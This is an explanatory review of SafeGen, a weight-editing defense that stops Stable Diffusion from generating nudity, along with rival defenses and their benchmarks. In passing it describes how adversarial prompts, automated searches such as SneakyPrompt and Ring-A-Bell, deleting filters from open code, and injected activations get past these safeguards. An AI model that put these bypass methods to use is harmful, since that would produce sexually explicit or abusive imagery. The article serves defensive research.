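# SafeGen: removing sexually explicit images from text-to-image models whatever the prompt

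## Why do defenses based on words fail to stop explicit images?

SafeGen is a method for preventing text-to-image models, which generate images from written descriptions, from producing sexually explicit pictures. It changes the model's weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training, so that nudity comes out as a mosaic. The method is text-agnostic because it trains on images alone. Xinfeng Li, Wenyuan Xu and colleagues at Zhejiang University, with Yuchen Yang of Johns Hopkins University, presented it in October 2024 at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), a leading venue for security research.

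Text-to-image models let anyone make pornography by typing a sentence. *SafeGen* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child sexual abuse material, that people had used AI to create thousands of images of child sexual abuse and had shared them on the dark web. Model makers and researchers had already built several defenses, but most of these relied at some point on a list of forbidden words or concepts, and some prompts still got past them.

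### From prompt to image

Li and colleagues worked on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a diffusion model whose code and weights anyone can download. It makes an image by gradually removing noise. A text encoder first converts the prompt into embeddings, one list of numbers for each word or piece of a word. The program then generates a random latent, a compressed numerical form of an image. At each of about fifty steps, a network called the U-Net predicts the noise in the current latent, and the program subtracts part of it. After the last step, a decoder expands the clean latent into pixels.

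The prompt influences the image through certain layers of the U-Net, the cross-attention layers. An attention layer multiplies its inputs by three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to get queries (Q), keys (K) and values (V), and combines them as follows:

output = softmax(QKᵀ / √m) V

The product QKᵀ measures how well each query matches each key. Dividing by √m, where m is the length of the vectors, keeps the scores in a workable range, and the softmax function turns them into weights that sum to one. The output is the weighted sum of the values. In a cross-attention layer, the queries come from the latent, while the keys and values come from the prompt's embeddings, so each region of the image takes its content from the words that match it best.

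In a self-attention layer, the queries, keys and values all come from the latent. The layer relates parts of the image to each other and takes no text as direct input, although the latent carries traces of the prompt from the cross-attention layers it has already passed through. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference between self-attention and cross-attention with two similar pictures of cars, only one of which came from a prompt containing the word "car". Cross-attention's contribution depended on the word, while self-attention contributed to the car's features in both pictures.

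Stable Diffusion also strengthens the prompt's effect by classifier-free guidance. At every step the U-Net makes one noise prediction with the prompt (the conditional one) and one with an empty prompt (the unconditional one), and the program combines them:

guided prediction = unconditional + η (conditional − unconditional)

The term in brackets is the difference the prompt makes, and η, usually 7.5, multiplies it. At that value, the guided prediction is 7.5 times the conditional prediction minus 6.5 times the unconditional one. The same U-Net makes both predictions, so editing its self-attention layers changes both, including the one made without a prompt.

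### The defenses of 2022 to 2024

The simplest defenses leave the model unchanged and filter its prompts or its images. An input filter refuses prompts that contain explicit words, but this achieves little. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) collected 4,703 prompts that real users had written and that were likely to produce inappropriate images. An automatic scorer rated only 1.5% of these prompts as toxic, yet Stable Diffusion produced inappropriate images from them 39% of the time, according to two image classifiers, one of which tends to overcount. The collection, known as I2P, has since become a standard test.

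Stable Diffusion's own output filter examines the finished image and replaces it with a black one if it looks explicit. Even this image filter relies on a fixed list of concepts. According to the *sd nsfw* model card on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, the filter compares the image with that list, which the developers keep hidden to make reverse-engineering harder. The filter also misses some explicit images (Li and colleagues report a miss rate of 23.8% for filters in their user study), and anyone who runs the open code can delete it.

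A more demanding remedy is to retrain the model on data from which a filter has removed explicit pictures. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, did this for version 2.0. Gandikota and colleagues still found exposed body parts in 417 of that model's images for the I2P prompts, compared with 796 for version 1.4. After users complained, Stability AI loosened the filter for version 2.1 so that it would remove fewer harmless images, according to the company's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022). Li and colleagues compared SafeGen with this later version. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*, the new base version continued the training of 2.0 for 220,000 more steps with the looser filter. Retraining takes a lot of computing time (200,000 hours, according to Li and colleagues), and the model can still learn from explicit images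 that the filter misses.

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which Schramowski and colleagues introduced together with I2P, steers the image during generation and needs no training. The U-Net makes the two predictions used in ordinary guidance, plus a third from a fixed text of twenty terms, including "sexual" and "nudity". Wherever the prediction for the user's prompt comes close to the prediction for this text, or points further in its direction, the program pushes the latent the other way. Four settings, from weak to maximum, determine how early and how strongly it pushes. A prompt that leads to a nude image without coming close to those twenty terms may trigger little or no correction. SLD is also part of the generation code, so a user can leave it out as easily as a filter.

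Weight edits avoid that last problem, since the change travels with the model. This is concept erasure: changing a model's weights so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of Gandikota and colleagues, needs only the concept's name. A frozen copy of the model supplies a training target that runs guidance in reverse:

target = unconditional − η (conditional on "nudity" − unconditional)

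Here η sets the strength of the erasure and equals 1 in the main version. Over 1,000 training steps, the edited copy learns to predict this target for the word "nudity", so the word steers image generation away from what it used to produce.

ESD has two main variants. ESD-x edits the cross-attention layers, and its inventors recommend it for artists' names. For nudity they recommend ESD-u, which trains the other layers instead, because nudity should disappear even when the prompt does not mention it. Li and colleagues describe ESD as an edit to the cross-attention layers, which is true only of ESD-x, so SafeGen's choice of layers was less novel than their description suggests. ESD-u still shares one feature with the word-based approach, since its training signal comes from a single word.

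Unified Concept Editing (UCE) dispenses with training altogether. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, recompute the matrices W_K and W_V of the cross-attention layers from a formula, in under a minute. The new matrix W minimizes the sum of two errors:

Σ ‖W c_i − v_i*‖² + Σ ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

The first sum runs over the embeddings c_i of concepts to edit, and the second over the embeddings c_j of concepts to preserve. For nudity, the target v_i* is the old matrix's output for an empty prompt, so the word "nudity" has roughly the same effect as no word at all. But the first sum contains only the concepts that someone has listed, and the edit affects other expressions only to the extent that their embeddings resemble the listed ones. In its inventors' own test, UCE removed less nudity than ESD-u, as they had expected because UCE edits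 only cross-attention.

### Words that nobody can list

An adversarial prompt is one that gets past a defense and still produces the forbidden image. Many of these prompts look harmless. Users find some by trial and error, and others come from automated search, which may produce ordinary words or strings that are meaningless to people.

Li and colleagues argue that such prompts succeed because their embeddings are far from those of the suppressed words. When ESD suppresses "nudity", it also suppresses words such as "naked", because the text encoder gives them similar embeddings. The name of an adult film performer has quite a different embedding, as do many innocent words with a second, sexual meaning, but the model has learned from its training data to associate them with explicit images. Nobody can list all such expressions in advance. Because nude images resemble one another, they conclude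 that a defense should remove the visual pattern, whatever the prompt's wording.

*Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024), which compares successive versions of Stable Diffusion, supports the point that a prompt can produce nudity without explicit words. It reports that versions 1.5 and 2.1 drew nude figures from prompts whose only sexual cue was a name from the art world, even when the user had asked for clothes. The later SD-XL produced safe images from the same kind of prompt. Its developers have not disclosed how, but the result suggests that a model built or trained differently can avoid the problem without anything like SafeGen.

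The claim about images is more open to dispute. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, agree that a broad concept such as "sexual" has too many expressions to collect, but they say the same of its visual forms, which vary in attire, pose and setting. Whether the images have enough in common depends largely on what a defense is supposed to remove. Bare bodies look alike in ways that a network could learn from a modest number of pictures, but sexual content need not include them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they use nudity as a measurable stand-in for explicitness.

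Cai and colleagues also show that a text-based defense can do much better than a list. They compare images generated with and without the unwanted concept, group the differences into clusters, and learn an artificial prompt for each cluster. During generation, the program steers away from the artificial prompt closest to the user's prompt. On the sexual prompts in I2P, the share of images that a classifier flagged fell from 54.5% to 1.7%. However, users wrote these prompts, and an attacker who searches for prompts that get past a particular defense is a harder test.

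### Concept erasure in 2026

Such searches still succeed against the older edits. In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), a group separate from SafeGen's, erased "nudity" with ESD and measured how far the model's noise predictions moved for related words. The prediction for "naked" shifted considerably, while those for "sexual" and "erotic" changed little. The edited model produced nudity for about 20% of the unmodified test prompts, and for 76% after an automated search had modified them. AdvUnlearn, which includes adversarial prompts in its training, lowered the rate after the search only to 65%. Combining it with a better-chosen training target lowered the rate to about 6%. That is a large improvement against one kind of attack, but *AEGIS* still describes robust erasure without damage to unrelated images as unsolved.

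It is also unclear whether erasure removes anything at all. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) audited six methods, including ESD and UCE but not SafeGen. They kept the prompts and the edited weights unchanged and added signals from the original model to the network's internal activity during generation. Nudity returned in 48% to 77% of images across the five methods they could test on it, in the more favorable of two set-ups, compared with at most 6% with random signals. The signals themselves carry information about nudity, so this does not prove that the concept had stayed in the edited weights. It does show that a model can stop producing a concept when prompted but still respond to signals for that concept added to its internal activity.

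Li and colleagues set SafeGen a narrower task. The attacker in their threat model can submit any prompt, whether written by hand, found by automated search or derived from another model's caption of an explicit picture. The defender can change any of the model's weights and add other defenses such as SLD. The defender must prevent explicit images under adversarial prompts and preserve the quality of images from ordinary ones. The threat model doesn't allow the attacker to alter the image generator, which suits a company that runs one on its own servers. It fits poorly with the complaint that users can delete a filter from open code, because those users also have the weights and can retrain them. The group addressed that threat only in later work.

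## How does SafeGen remove explicit images without using text?

SafeGen retrains a small part of Stable Diffusion 1.4 so that noise that would have become a naked body becomes a mosaic instead. A diffusion model learns by predicting the noise added to a picture, which it can do without a caption. Li and colleagues therefore kept the usual training procedure, but left the prompt empty and changed the output the network is trained to produce for explicit pictures.

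### From image triplets to a mosaic

The training data consist of 100 triplets, each containing a pornographic image, the same image with a mosaic over its explicit parts, and an unrelated everyday photo of people. The everyday photos are included because an edit that stops the model from generating naked bodies could easily damage its images of clothed ones. A neural network called Anti-DeepNude adds the mosaic in blocks 1/25 of the image's width and height, or 20 pixels a side for a 500 by 500 image. Automating this step spared the researchers from handling explicit images themselves. SafeGen therefore needs no list of explicit words, but it does depend on Anti-DeepNude to detect which parts of an image are explicit.

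Stable Diffusion's encoder converts the three images into latents, z₀ⁿ for the nude image, z₀ᵐ for the mosaic and z₀ᵇ for the benign photo. The training program adds random noise to them, using the same noise for the nude and mosaic latents. The U-Net receives the noisy nude latent and the noisy benign latent, each with an empty prompt, and predicts the noise. The program compares each prediction with a target and adjusts the matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V in the self-attention layers. All other weights, including the cross-attention weights, stay fixed.

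For the benign photo, the target is simply the noise that the program added. The preservation loss sums the squared errors over the noise steps t:

L_p = Σ ‖ε*(z_tᵇ, t) − ε_tᵇ‖²

Here ε* is the edited U-Net's prediction and ε_tᵇ is the noise. This is how diffusion models normally train, so it keeps the edited layers' behavior close to what it was before.

For the nude image, the target has to lead somewhere else. Suppose that noise ε simply adds to the latent, so that the U-Net sees z₀ⁿ + ε. Subtracting the U-Net's prediction should leave the mosaic:

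(z₀ⁿ + ε) − prediction = z₀ᵐ

Rearranging gives the target, and the mosaic loss is the squared distance from it:

prediction = z₀ⁿ − z₀ᵐ + ε

L_m = ‖ε*(z₀ⁿ + ε) − (z₀ⁿ − z₀ᵐ + ε)‖²

Li and colleagues write the difference between the noisy latents instead of the clean ones. If the noise is simply added, the two differences are equal, because both latents received the same noise and subtracting one from the other cancels it.

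Suppose one value is 0.8 in the nude latent and 0.2 in the mosaic latent, and the noise is 0.5. The U-Net receives 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. An unedited U-Net that predicts the noise correctly would output 0.5, and subtracting that would restore the nude value of 0.8. The new target is 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.1, and subtracting that from 1.3 leaves 0.2, the mosaic value. Where the mosaic covers nothing, the two latents are nearly the same and the target is close to the ordinary noise, so the loss mainly pushes the U-Net to change its predictions in the covered regions.

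Training minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses:

L = 0.1 L_m + 0.9 L_p

Training runs for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 1e-5, with one triplet per batch and gradients accumulated over five batches. If each step is one update of the weights, training uses each triplet about fifty times. One A100 graphics processor with 40 GB of memory is enough.

### The formulas and the released code

Noise does not simply add to the latent in Stable Diffusion. The real schedule shrinks the latent as the noise grows:

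z_t = √ā_t z₀ + √(1 − ā_t) ε

The factor ā_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t increases. The generation rule that Li and colleagues give in their background section contains such factors, so their derivation is a simplification. Solving the real equation for the prediction that leads to the mosaic gives

prediction = ε + √(ā_t / (1 − ā_t)) (z₀ⁿ − z₀ᵐ)

so the correction should be large when there is little noise and small when there is a lot. At ā_t = 0.64, the numbers above give a noisy latent of 0.94 and an exact target of 1.3. The simplified target of 1.1 would lead to 0.35, which is closer to the mosaic than to the nude image but is not the mosaic.

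The mosaic loss also differs between versions of the paper. In the conference version, the formula compares the prediction at each step with the total noise from all steps. Taken literally, this would make the program overshoot. With two steps, it would subtract 1.1 twice and end at −0.9. In the first version, from April 2024, Li and colleagues add up the predictions before comparing them with the total, which fits the derivation. But that formula lacks the squared distance, so a program that minimized it would push the predictions down without limit. The training program probably doesn't compute either formula exactly. The most natural reading is that it picks one noise level at a time, as diffusion training usually does, and adds the difference between the two latents to the target.

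The group has released its code. The README, which appears in Ecosyste.ms' *safegen_ccs2024*, an entry in an index of open-source software, lists the same loss weights, learning rate and number of steps as the paper. The README does not define the loss, which is in the training script, so it does not show which form of the target the program uses. Repeating the data preparation takes some effort because the original Anti-DeepNude repository is no longer available, though the group shares a copy on request for academic work. The SafeGen repository dates from December 2023 and had its last recorded update in July 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms.

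The edited weights are also public, on Hugging Face as *SafeGen-Pretrained-Weights*. The example script in the model card runs them together with Safe Latent Diffusion at its maximum setting, so its results reflect both defenses, not SafeGen alone.

### Which of the two predictions protects the image?

Li and colleagues explain SafeGen's effect through classifier-free guidance, which combines a prediction made with the prompt and one made without it. They say the edit makes the unprompted prediction corrupt explicit regions without interfering with the prompted one. Since the unprompted prediction does not depend on the prompt, this would explain why the wording makes no difference.

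To support their explanation, they modified the unprompted process, kept the prompt's embedding the same, and compared the resulting images with the originals. The new images were hard to interpret and had little to do with the prompt, so the unprompted prediction clearly matters. But the demonstration does not show that corrupting this prediction would produce a mosaic, and the guidance formula suggests that it would do the reverse.

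At the usual guidance strength, the unprompted prediction has a weight of −6.5. Take the noisy latent of 1.3 again, and suppose that both predictions start at 0.5, which leads to the nude value of 0.8. If the edit changes only the unprompted prediction, to 1.1, the result is

7.5 × 0.5 − 6.5 × 1.1 = −3.4

Subtracting −3.4 from 1.3 gives 4.7. The mosaic is at 0.2, so guidance has pushed the latent past the nude value and away from the mosaic. If both predictions change to 1.1, the guided prediction is also 1.1 and the latent lands on the mosaic. In general, the guided prediction moves toward the mosaic only if the prompted prediction shifts more than 6.5/7.5 (about 87%) as far as the unprompted one.

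The protection must therefore come largely from the prompted prediction. This is an inference from the formula that Li and colleagues do not draw, but it fits how the network runs, since the edited layers operate in both predictions. The paper's notation also marks the prompted prediction as coming from the edited U-Net. The edit can change this prediction even though it leaves the cross-attention weights unchanged.

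The example is much simpler than real generation, which takes many steps and starts from two predictions that already differ. A push away from the mosaic also might not produce a clear nude image. It could ruin the picture, as in the group's demonstration, leaving nothing explicit. But SafeGen typically produces a recognizable mosaic for an explicit prompt, as one would expect if both predictions had changed. A direct test would use the edited weights for one prediction and the original weights for the other. The paper doesn't report such a test, but anyone with the released weights could run it.

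How far SafeGen is text-agnostic depends on where its protection acts. If it acted in the unprompted prediction, no prompt could affect it. In the prompted pass, however, self-attention receives features that the prompt has already influenced. SafeGen's training used only empty prompts, so the edited layers were not trained on such features. They may well respond to a naked body in the same way whatever prompt produced it, but the design doesn't guarantee this, and an unusual prompt might produce features that they fail to detect. SafeGen's training is text-agnostic, but whether the model withstands every prompt has to be tested by experiment.

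### Why self-attention?

Convolutional layers also process the image without direct text input, but Li and colleagues preferred self-attention, mainly because it can use the whole figure to locate an explicit region, while a convolution combines neighboring points. Self-attention also handles large and small objects within one layer, whereas a convolutional network picks up different sizes in different layers. Changing only the self-attention layers alters fewer weights, which keeps the model closer to the original.

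These reasons are plausible, but the evidence for them is weak. Li and colleagues say that editing self-attention alone worked better than editing all the text-independent parts with the same settings, but neither version of the paper gives figures for this. Using the same settings may also have favored the smaller edit, since a learning rate and step count that suit a few layers can be wrong for many more, and 100 triplets are little data for a large edit. The comparison also doesn't isolate convolution. Editing the convolutional layers alone would have tested the stated reasons more directly.

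Later work suggests that self-attention is a useful place to intervene. *TRCE* (2025), another erasure method for Stable Diffusion 1.4, fine-tunes the self-attention layers and the query matrices of the cross-attention layers. Those query matrices also take their input from the image, so SafeGen could have included them without using any text. However, *TRCE* is not text-agnostic, because before tuning these visual layers it edits the model using a set of synonyms placed in fifteen prompt templates. To preserve ordinary images, it uses 2,000 samples generated from an empty prompt, while SafeGen uses 100 photos.

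### Newer generators

SafeGen depends on layers that take no text as direct input, and some later generators have none. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, a family of models from the company Black Forest Labs, replace the U-Net with a multimodal diffusion transformer. As Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SafeRoPE*, describe it, this network processes the prompt and the image as one sequence of tokens, which are vectors that each stand for a piece of text or a patch of the image. Its joint attention stacks the two kinds of token together:

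output = softmax([Q_text; Q_image] [K_text; K_image]ᵀ / √m) [V_text; V_image]

Each image patch draws on the words and the other patches in the same operation, and the words also draw on the image.

*FreeFlux* (2025) reports that the 12-billion-parameter model FLUX.1-dev has 57 blocks. The first 19 have separate matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V for text and image, and the other 38 use one set for both. A developer copying SafeGen's edit could train only the image matrices in the first 19 blocks, but this would still alter how the image responds to words, because the same calculation compares image queries with both image and text keys. In the other 38, any edit to the shared matrices also changes how the model processes text.

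This obstacle is smaller than it first appears, because if SafeGen's protection already works largely through the prompted prediction, it never needed a strict separation from text. The training would still need only images and an empty prompt. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX predict a velocity, roughly the direction between image and noise, instead of the noise itself, but one can calculate the velocity that leads to a mosaic in much the same way. The greater danger is that editing shared matrices could harm ordinary images by making the model follow harmless prompts less well. Memory is also a problem, because at two bytes per parameter, the weights of FLUX.1-dev take up 24 GB before training begins, more than half the memory of the processor that Li and colleagues used.

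Nobody appears to have published a version of SafeGen for either model. Yang and colleagues call methods built for the U-Net's cross-attention "structurally incompatible" with the new design. *ForceForget* (2026) reports that its cross-attention adapter would need further changes to work on FLUX, and for lack of computing power it tests the adapter on SDXL, an older model with a U-Net. SafeGen makes a different kind of edit, so these claims don't directly cover it. "Incompatible" is too strong even for cross-attention methods, because *Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) compares its own method with UCE and ESD on FLUX.1-dev, so at least some form of both can run there. That comparison does not include SafeGen.

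One defense designed for FLUX, EraseAnything, combines fine-tuning with changes to the attention maps. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) argues that such methods make too little use of joint attention, and that image editing with these models had no effective protection before its own proposal. Li and colleagues had hoped to extend SafeGen to image-to-image and text-to-video models.

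*SafeRoPE* offers the best clue to whether a small, targeted edit could work in joint attention. An attention layer consists of many parallel units called heads, and FLUX has more than a thousand across its layers. For each head, Yang and colleagues collect queries and keys from explicit prompts and find the few directions along which these vectors mostly lie. They score a new vector from 0 to 1 by the share of its squared length that falls along those directions. They select only the heads in which scores above 0.7 are at least 50 percentage points more common for unsafe prompts than for safe ones. During generation, the method leaves the model's weights unchanged and rotates the unsafe part of each query and key in those heads, with larger rotations for higher scores.

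The choice of heads matters because disturbing every head damaged the images. A version of SafeGen for FLUX might likewise do better by training a few chosen heads rather than whole layers. *SafeRoPE* builds its training prompts around explicit seed words, so it leaves open whether images alone would be enough. FLUX also needs a decoder, so editing the decoder, as the group later did in a method called Patronus, would avoid the question of joint attention.

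## How well does SafeGen work against ordinary and adversarial prompts?

Li and colleagues tested SafeGen on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with three collections of prompts meant to produce explicit images and one collection of harmless captions. By their count, it removed 92.7% to 99.4% of the nudity and left ordinary images almost unchanged. Other groups have since found that it removes a lot of nudity too, but one group's figures are well below the original ones.

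### The benchmark

The researchers took the 931 sexual prompts from I2P, a collection of prompts by real users. They made another 400 with SneakyPrompt, an automated attack that replaces telltale words while keeping the prompt's sexual meaning. The SneakyPrompt-N variant replaces them with natural words, and SneakyPrompt-P uses invented ones. The largest set, NSFW-56k, has 56,000 captions of pornographic pictures. A captioning model generated several captions for each picture, and the researchers kept the best match. The harmless prompts are 25,000 captions that people wrote for 5,000 photographs in COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes.

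The main measure is the nudity removal rate (NRR). A detector called NudeNet counts exposed body parts in the images from the original and the protected model:

NRR = 100 × (original count − protected count) / original count

On NSFW-56k the count fell from 4,533 to 27, so the rate is 4,506 / 4,533 = 99.4%. The rate is negative when the count rises. At its weakest setting, SLD produced 16.9% more exposed buttocks than the unprotected model.

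For harmless prompts, the CLIP score measures how well each image matches its caption, and higher is better. FID compares the generated images as a group with real photographs, and lower is better.

| Defense | NRR, SneakyPrompt-N | NRR, SneakyPrompt-P | NRR, I2P | NRR, NSFW-56k | CLIP, COCO | FID, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 24.56 | 20.05 |
| SafeGen | 98.2% | 98.0% | 92.7% | 99.4% | 24.33 | 20.31 |
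| ESD | 84.2% | 85.3% | 63.9% | 74.4% | 23.97 | 20.36 |
| SLD Max | 81.8% | 80.3% | 82.6% | 73.6% | 23.03 | 27.57 |
| Safety filter | 71.2% | 71.4% | 74.7% | 72.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 64.9% | 54.1% | 47.5% | 66.4% | 24.53 | 18.27 |

SafeGen removed the most nudity on every set and made ordinary images only slightly worse. SLD Max, which came closest to it on I2P, made them noticeably worse. But the scores for ordinary images come from COCO, whose everyday scenes rarely include bare skin, so they are weak evidence of how SafeGen affects harmless pictures that resemble the ones it learned to blur.

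Li and colleagues don't say how many images they used for the count of 4,533. One image for each of the 56,000 captions would mean about one exposed part in every twelve images, which seems very low for captions of pornography, so the count may come from a subset. The count was higher in the April 2024 version, which reported a fall from 6,403 parts to 58. The conference version leaves out parts such as feet and armpits, which may explain the difference.

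The result does not seem to depend on the particular training pictures. Li and colleagues trained SafeGen five times, each time on a different random set of 100 triplets, and the five models left between 27 and 32 exposed parts on NSFW-56k. They also ran NudeNet on 1,500 harmless images of people. The detector found 14 to 28 exposed parts in the images from the five models and 20 in those from the original model, which the researchers attribute to detector errors. They treat these counts as a check on false positives, but a count of exposed parts can't show whether the model blurred a harmless picture, so they needed people to judge that.

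### The user study

Eighty-two adults, 53 men and 29 women, looked at batches of images and counted the explicit ones. In the largest of these tests, each defense produced 100 images from adversarial prompts. On average, participants judged 0.07% of SafeGen's images explicit, compared with 22.35% for the safety filter (the paper's introduction gives 23.8%). They also compared 1,500 harmless images from SafeGen with the original model's versions, and reported that SafeGen had wrongly altered fewer than 1.4%.

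The 0.07% is a share of judgments, about six of the 8,200 made by 82 people who each judged the same 100 images. It is strong evidence that these images were safe, but weaker evidence about the model. Even if none of the 100 was explicit, the model's true rate of explicit images could be as high as about 3%, because at that rate a sample of 100 would contain none about one time in twenty.

The study answers the objection to NRR that a blurred body might escape the detector and still look explicit to a person. It also shows that NRR can overstate how well other defenses work. Participants still found many of the images from ESD and SLD explicit, although these methods had removed most of the exposed body parts. Li and colleagues suggest that the methods had clothed the figures without making the scene less sexual.

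The researchers also applied Anti-DeepNude, the tool that made SafeGen's training mosaics, directly to finished images. Participants still judged 45.83% of those explicit. SafeGen learned from the same kind of mosaic but almost never produced an image that people found explicit. It probably destroys much more of the picture than the mosaic covers, which would help explain why it scored so well. Li and colleagues refer to its "complete image moderation."

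### Conflicting figures for SneakyPrompt-N

The 98.2% on SneakyPrompt-N is less certain than it looks. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues combined SafeGen with SLD and ESD, using 200 random prompts from each set and three images per prompt. SafeGen alone removed 92.8% of the nudity there, and the combination with SLD Max removed 98.2%. Two more of SafeGen's main results also match a combination:

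| Measure | SafeGen in the main results | SafeGen alone in the combination test | Combination with the same figure as the main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRR, SneakyPrompt-N | 98.2% | 92.8% | SafeGen with SLD Max |
| CLIP score, SneakyPrompt-N | 16.83 | 17.79 | SafeGen with SLD Strong |
| LPIPS, COCO | 0.787 | 0.805 | SafeGen with SLD Weak |

(LPIPS measures how different two images look, here the generated image and the photograph, so lower is better.)

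The April 2024 version has the same pattern. Li and colleagues report 97.8% both for SafeGen in the main results and for SafeGen with SLD Max, but 91.7% for SafeGen alone in the combination experiment. Neither version explains the match. Sample size may not account for the difference between the two experiments. The researchers don't say how many of the 400 SneakyPrompt prompts belong to each variant, but if they split them evenly, 200 prompts would be all of SneakyPrompt-N.

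A third experiment, which varied the loss weights and used one image per prompt, gives 99.0% for SafeGen's standard settings. The April version gives 95.2% for the same test, though the CLIP score is 17.85 in both.

Small changes in how the images are generated also affect the removal rate. In the April version, Li and colleagues varied the number of denoising steps from 25 to 150, and NRR varied between 90.3% and 98.6% with no steady trend. SafeGen's removal rate on these prompts is therefore best treated as a range of about 90% to 99%, which is still above ESD's 84.2%.

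### What a low CLIP score rewards

Li and colleagues also report CLIP scores for the explicit prompts, and they treat a lower score as safer. SafeGen has the lowest score on every prompt set. On NSFW-56k, it scores 17.16, compared with 26.61 for the original model and 22.71 for SLD Max.

This measure favors a defense that ruins the image. The score is the similarity between the embedding of the whole prompt and the embedding of the image, and a lower score counts as better. A prompt for an explicit scene usually has harmless parts as well, such as the room, the light and the number of people. A defense that draws the same people clothed in the same room matches those parts, so it gets a worse score than one that produces a blur matching nothing in the prompt.

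Adding ESD to SafeGen improved safety as measured by NRR, which rose from 92.8% to 96.0%, but worsened it as measured by CLIP score, which rose from 17.79 to 19.93. The CLIP score probably rose because ESD adds clothing to the figures, which leaves SafeGen less to blur, so more of the requested scene remains.

The user study has the same problem. Participants rated how faithfully each image followed its explicit prompt, and Li and colleagues again treat a low rating as a success. SafeGen's average was 0.16, although the scale they describe runs from 1 to 10. The low CLIP scores and ratings confirm that SafeGen's images don't match explicit prompts, but they give no reason to prefer a blur to a safe, recognizable image.

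### Tests by other groups

In *SafeGuider*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared SafeGen with their own defense, which checks the prompt's embedding and drops words from prompts it classifies as unsafe. They also used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and NudeNet, and generated three images per prompt. Three of their six prompt sets replace explicit words with less obvious ones, and the other three add strings that look meaningless to people.

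| Prompt set | Kind | NRR, SafeGen | NRR, ESD | Attack success, SafeGen | Attack success, ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| META | replaced words | 79.0% | 80.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| I2P | replaced words | 58.6% | 81.0% | 54.1% | 32.4% |
| SneakyPrompt | replaced words | 85.6% | 83.6% | 15.0% | 38.5% |
| MMA | added strings | 92.3% | 80.9% | 19.1% | 51.1% |
| Ring-A-Bell | added strings | 76.8% | 59.0% | 41.0% | 84.8% |
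| P4D | added strings | 73.3% | 58.6% | 70.0% | 77.9% |

Qi and colleagues call META and MMA "in-domain" and the other sets "out-of-domain." These labels refer to SafeGuider's training data and don't apply to SafeGen.

The results partly support the idea behind SafeGen. Against added strings, which exploit the text encoder most directly, SafeGen's removal rate is 11 to 18 percentage points higher than ESD's. Against replaced words, the two perform about equally on META and SneakyPrompt, but SafeGen does much worse on I2P. All six of SafeGen's removal rates are below 92.7%, the lowest rate that Li and colleagues reported.

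Attack success can be high even when the nudity removal rate (NRR) is high. If a defense reduces four exposed body parts in an image to one, it has removed 75% of them, but the image is still explicit. That is how P4D can have an NRR of 73.3% and a success rate of 70.0%. The success rate matters more to someone running an image service.

The two groups disagree most on I2P. Li and colleagues report 92.7% for SafeGen and 63.9% for ESD, while Qi and colleagues report 58.6% and 81.0%. A stricter list of body parts would probably have lowered both figures, so it can't easily explain why SafeGen's fell and ESD's rose. Both groups did find that SafeGen performed worst on I2P. This may be because I2P prompts come from an AI art-sharing site and often ask for paintings or illustrations, while SafeGen learned from a hundred images in a pornography collection. None of these studies tested photographs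 and illustrations separately.

Jing, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PromptSafe*, ranked SafeGen above SafeGuider, the reverse of the ranking above. Their own method adds a learned artificial word to the prompt. On sexual prompts from I2P, a classifier flagged 72.64% of the original model's images, 11.44% of SafeGuider's and 2.49% of SafeGen's. The lowest rate for any method was 1.99%. These percentages all fit a test of 201 images, in which SafeGen would have produced five flagged images and the best methods four.

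However, SafeGen had the lowest CLIP score on harmless prompts of all the methods they compared, 24.64 against 26.56 for the original model. That conflicts with Qi and colleagues, who found a much smaller drop on COCO, from 28.41 to 28.33, in agreement with the original paper.

The conflict may arise because Jing and colleagues tested SafeGen together with a second defense, SLD Max, in which case their figures describe both. They don't say whether they did, but the example script on Hugging Face runs the two together. They report 3.27 seconds per image for SafeGen and 0.58 for the original model. SafeGen only changes the values of existing weights, so it should add almost no time, whereas SLD Max adds computation at every step. When Li and colleagues added SLD Max to SafeGen, the CLIP score on harmless prompts fell to 22.85, which is 1.71 below the original model and close to the drop of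 1.92 that Jing and colleagues found. The share of violent images in Jing and colleagues' test also fell, from about 28% to 10%. SafeGen isn't trained to remove violence, but SLD steers generation away from it.

Each of these groups compared SafeGen with its own method and ranked that method first or joint first at removing sexual content. A test by people with no competing defense would be stronger evidence.

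### Lost meaning and over-censorship

Jing and colleagues say that SafeGen often produces "semantically void or vague outputs" where their own method produces a safe image that still follows the prompt. In *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models* (NeurIPS 2025), Ahn and Jung say that SafeGen also leaves visible artifacts and censors harmless content, but they offer little evidence for this because their main comparisons don't include SafeGen.

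The complaint about SafeGen's empty images is fair, but it matters mainly for users whose innocent prompts happen to lead to nudity, because they get a ruined picture and no explanation. Someone deliberately seeking pornography has no claim to a pleasant substitute. Li and colleagues propose combining SafeGen with methods that put clothes on the figures, and their result with ESD suggests that this would keep more of the scene.

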